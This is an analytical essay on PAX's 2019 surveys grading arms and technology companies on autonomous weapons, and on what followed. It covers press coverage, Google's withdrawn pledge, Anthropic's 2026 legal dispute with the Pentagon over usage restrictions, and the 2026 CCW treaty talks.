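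Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) did not make clear whether an operator has to approve a target before its Mini Harpy attacks. The weapon can search for 120 minutes and has a range of 100 kilometres. IAI said that it waits for a target to appear and then "attacks and destroys the hostile threat within seconds". IAI also said that the operator keeps control until the last moment and can stop the attack at any stage. Both statements may be true, but being able to stop the attack is useful only if the operator has time to understand what the weapon has found, and a few seconds is not long to distinguish a fighter from a bystander.

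Slijper had an outside assessment of another Israeli weapon, the Orbiter 1K. According to SIPRI, the weapon can find, track and attack targets with complete autonomy, though it also has a mode with a human in the loop. This is better evidence than an advertisement, but it still describes what the weapon can do, not how soldiers use it. An army could keep a person in the decision by always using the second mode, but PAX would still have reason to worry, because the main safeguard would then be the choice of mode.

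Seven of the ten companies that Slijper names in his text as high concern make loitering munitions: IAI, Elbit and Rafael of Israel, AVIC and CASC of China, Rostec of Russia, and STM. The other three, Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon, are among the world's largest arms producers, and their relevant work was more varied. Raytheon had launched more than two dozen small Coyote drones as a swarm, and said such swarms could be used for anything from surveillance to strikes on moving targets. Boeing's main example was a refuelling drone, the MQ-25 Stingray. Slijper thought it could later evolve into an armed version, which is a much weaker reason for concern than a weapon already on sale.

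### Where the answers came from

European arms makers were much more willing to answer than American ones. Six European firms replied, including all four with the top grade, while Northrop Grumman was the only American company to reply. Some Chinese firms did not reply because the emails to them bounced, but AVIC and the maritime robot maker Yunzhou had working addresses and did not reply either.

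Political pressure at home may have made the question easier for some European firms to answer. In early 2019 the Federation of German Industries, the country's main industry association, said that a machine must not make the final decision to use a weapon against people, and called on the German government to support a binding ban. Yet Rheinmetall, the only wholly German company in the arms survey, did not answer PAX's questions. Nine of the 15 European firms did not answer, so European firms differed from the others only in degree.

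The technology survey had a different pattern. Of the 11 official answers that Gronlund reports, four came from the six Israeli firms surveyed, three from the 20 American firms, two from the eight British, French and German firms, and none from China. The numbers are small, but they count against a simple explanation based on national attitudes, because none of the four Israeli arms makers surveyed answered PAX's questions. Three of the four Israeli technology firms that answered told PAX that their products had nothing to do with weapons or that they would keep customers from using them for military purposes, which is easier to tell a peace organisation than how a missile chooses its target.

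## What effect did the surveys have, and do the companies' positions still hold?

PAX asked companies for a public commitment backed by internal safeguards, and governments for a treaty. Seven years later there is no treaty, and Google, the best-known company to get the top grade, has withdrawn its pledge. There is no public evidence that either survey changed a decision by a company, an investor or a parliament.

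### How the press reported the surveys

Much of the coverage of the technology survey came from a single story by the news agency AFP, *Amazon, Microsoft, 'putting world at risk of killer AI'* (Ahmed, 2019). The story, published on 22 August 2019, named Amazon, Microsoft and Intel among the companies "putting the world at risk through killer robot development". It reached readers in Hong Kong through the South China Morning Post's *US tech giants ‘putting world at risk of killer AI’, study finds*, in Ireland through The Journal (2019) and in the Philippines through Rappler.

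PAX's press release had said the companies "might be" doing this. AFP dropped the "might", which turned a possible and perhaps unintended contribution into an accusation. But AFP did list PAX's three criteria in its second sentence, and "killer robot development" was PAX's own phrase, so PAX deserves some of the blame.

The exaggeration may also have made the criticism easier to dismiss. A cloud-computing company can deny building killer robots without answering PAX's question about what its customers may do. An opinion piece in International Business Times, which called the survey "vitally important", was closer to the findings. It criticised Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir for having no comprehensive policy to keep their technology out of such weapons.

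Reports on the arms survey had similar problems. Inverse wrote that PAX "had fifty arms producers participate in a survey", although 39 of them never replied. A text on the website of Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, described the Turkish Kargu as a drone "that can select targets based on facial recognition", but Slijper had reported only that its maker was working on this capability. PAX's opinion piece in Global Issues, *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines* (2019), was more careful and acknowledged that "right now these weapons are under human control".

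### Did anyone act on the grades?

People cited the surveys. The Arms Control Association reported the technology survey's results, and the policy site Digital Watch summarised the criteria in *New report looks at the role of tech companies*. But some of the attention came from PAX itself or from organisations with similar aims. Two of the survey's authors wrote the article in the Clingendael Spectator, and the Future of Life Institute, which published a long summary, had drawn up the 2018 pledge against the weapons.

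There is no public sign that a pension fund used the grades to exclude a company or that a parliament relied on them in a vote. Either would be stronger evidence that the surveys had an effect. The European Parliament called for a ban in September 2018, almost a year before the first survey, so its support for one doesn't show that the grades influenced it.

Investors also had less reason to act than they had with cluster munitions. A fund can easily sell its shares in seven producers of a weapon that a treaty prohibits. But PAX rated 21 technology firms "high concern", including Amazon, Microsoft and Intel, whose shares almost any fund that tracks the American market will own.

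Showing that a survey changed a company's policy would require a new policy and a reason to link it to PAX. Siemens and Thales told PAX in 2019 that they were preparing ethical principles or a charter, but this means they had begun the work before they answered.

Amazon did not answer PAX, but by 2023 its cloud business had a responsible-AI policy that prohibited customers from using its AI services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. This is close to the contract clause PAX had recommended, although "authorisation" is weaker than meaningful human control. Amazon may well have adopted the policy without thinking of PAX, since four years had passed and other AI suppliers were also writing rules for their customers.

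The surveys' most certain effect was to get some companies to put their positions in writing, and anyone can now compare those positions with what the companies did next. PAX had said the project aimed to raise awareness among companies and work towards policies.

### The graded companies after 2019

Google's pledge lasted until February 2025, when the company removed from its AI Principles the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

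Google still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. But PAX did not accept general ethical principles as a commitment in 2019, so Google would lose its top grade under that rule. This would not mean that Google has begun to build autonomous weapons.

Google had moved back towards military work before it dropped the pledge. Microsoft won the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract in October 2019, two months after the technology survey, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021. In December 2022 the Pentagon divided a replacement worth up to $9 billion among Google and three companies the survey had rated of "high concern", Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

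Microsoft's headset project for the US Army went to Anduril in 2025. Later that year Microsoft showed that a supplier can enforce a limit on a military customer. It disabled some services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, but only after *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store surveillance of Palestinians. The limit concerned mass surveillance, not weapons. Still, a cloud company can cut off a customer's access to its product, which a missile maker cannot do after delivery.

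Palantir and Anduril went much further into military work. Palantir became the main supplier of the software that grew out of Project Maven, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of its contract to about $1.3 billion. The software now helps commanders find and choose targets, much as Kayser and Beck feared when they wrote about image analysis in 2019. Anduril, which PAX had classed as a technology firm, now makes loitering munitions and an unmanned combat aircraft. PAX's "high concern" rating looks like a good prediction of the direction of both companies' business, but this doesn't show that their weapons lack meaningful human control.

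The positions of the best-practice arms makers are harder to check. In 2023 EDGE, a state-owned Emirati arms group that also makes loitering munitions, bought a majority stake in Milrem. Milrem may have kept its rule that humans must control weapons, but its new owner can change the rule, and PAX had no promise from EDGE. QinetiQ's rule was an internal policy. An outsider would notice if the company sold a weapon that plainly broke it, but not if its ethics committee began to interpret "human intervention" more loosely.

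SoftBank sold the robot maker Boston Dynamics to the carmaker Hyundai in 2021. SoftBank's answer to PAX had described its own intentions, which did not bind Hyundai.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon challenged a restriction of the kind PAX had recommended. The supplier was Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the language model Claude. It was founded in 2021, so the surveys did not cover it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for them, for example by permitting offensive cyber operations, but its contracts prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

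Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see what military users typed, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. If the Pentagon had quietly broken the terms, Anthropic would probably not have known.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. The department's head, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. According to the district court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude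 without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on civilian work. In early March the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI meanwhile announced its own agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that agreement were "safety theater".

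Anthropic's reasons differed from PAX's. It said publicly that current AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that it had offered to help the Pentagon make it more reliable. The company accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. Anthropic could therefore drop its restriction if AI became more reliable, but PAX's moral objection would still apply.

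The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged its actions in two courts. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The court found no evidence that the company could sabotage a deployed model, and noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". The court also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

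After the ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in the other case. The majority held that Hegseth had stayed within his authority, because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November.

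Anthropic kept its restriction but lost much of its business with the Pentagon. In the appeals case, it presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The National Security Agency still began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, as it did when Google left Project Maven, so one company's refusal again did little to keep AI out of autonomous weapons.

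Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, much as staff had protested in 2018, when their action encouraged PAX. This time they were defending a competitor's right to refuse work, and the government could punish Anthropic in a way that Google had never faced over Maven.

### Who should decide?

Companies have a good argument for setting limits when they know more than the customer about how a product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about the military's expertise. A manufacturer that believes its product will kill the wrong people has a reason to refuse a sale even if it is legal. The law may also be out of date. Anthropic made this point mainly about surveillance, where AI can combine scattered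 personal data in ways that legislators did not foresee, but it also applies to weapons that no specific treaty covers.

The opposing argument is that people whom voters can remove should make decisions about war. Voters did not elect Amodei or the Google executives who wrote a set of principles in 2018 and replaced it in 2025. If every important supplier set its own limits, a country's defence policy would depend partly on company boards, and soldiers might discover a restriction in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic had told the Pentagon that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If so, the company would have had a role in particular military decisions, which is much harder to defend than refusing a type of use in advance. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy.

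Judge Katsas also raised a more technical point in the government's favor at the May hearing, observing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A military has a legitimate interest in knowing that a product it depends on will do what it ordered. But unpredictability is also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, so the point supports caution about the technology as much as about the company.

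The democratic argument gives a government good grounds to buy from another supplier. It is a weaker defence of penalties that reach a company's civilian business, because the government can still decide how to fight when a supplier declines a contract. It also has little force where the customer is not an elected government, and several companies in the surveys came from China. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If companies come to believe this, fewer will make the public commitments PAX asked for.

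Legislation would remove much of the disagreement. The Pentagon demanded only uses that were legal, so a law banning weapons without meaningful human control would have made Anthropic's clause on autonomous warfare largely unnecessary.

### The treaty talks in 2026

States did not agree on such a law in 2026. The 128 countries in the CCW held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November and agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The conference president told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expected the work to separate weapons that the law of war forbids from those that states may use under regulation.

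The decision does not require the instrument to be legally binding. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), a group of government experts will report in 2028. Russia used the consensus rule to block formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegations continued informally. The United States, which had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in the Pentagon the month before, proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

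EU diplomats said the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Together with the United States and Russia, these countries are home to 29 of the 50 arms makers Slijper surveyed. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Belgium, which wanted firmer rules, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

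PAX and its allies had nevertheless gained support since 2019, when 29 states called for a ban. By 2026 a majority of the states at the conference favoured a legally binding agreement, though this could regulate some weapons without banning them all. But the countries with the technology were the most reluctant. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the result "a watered-down mandate". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

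PAX has continued to examine companies, most recently in its 2026 study with Privacy International, but it does not seem to have sent the 2019 questionnaire again or published new grades. Its Killer Robots page still features *Don't be evil?*, which gave Google the top grade for a pledge the company has since withdrawn.
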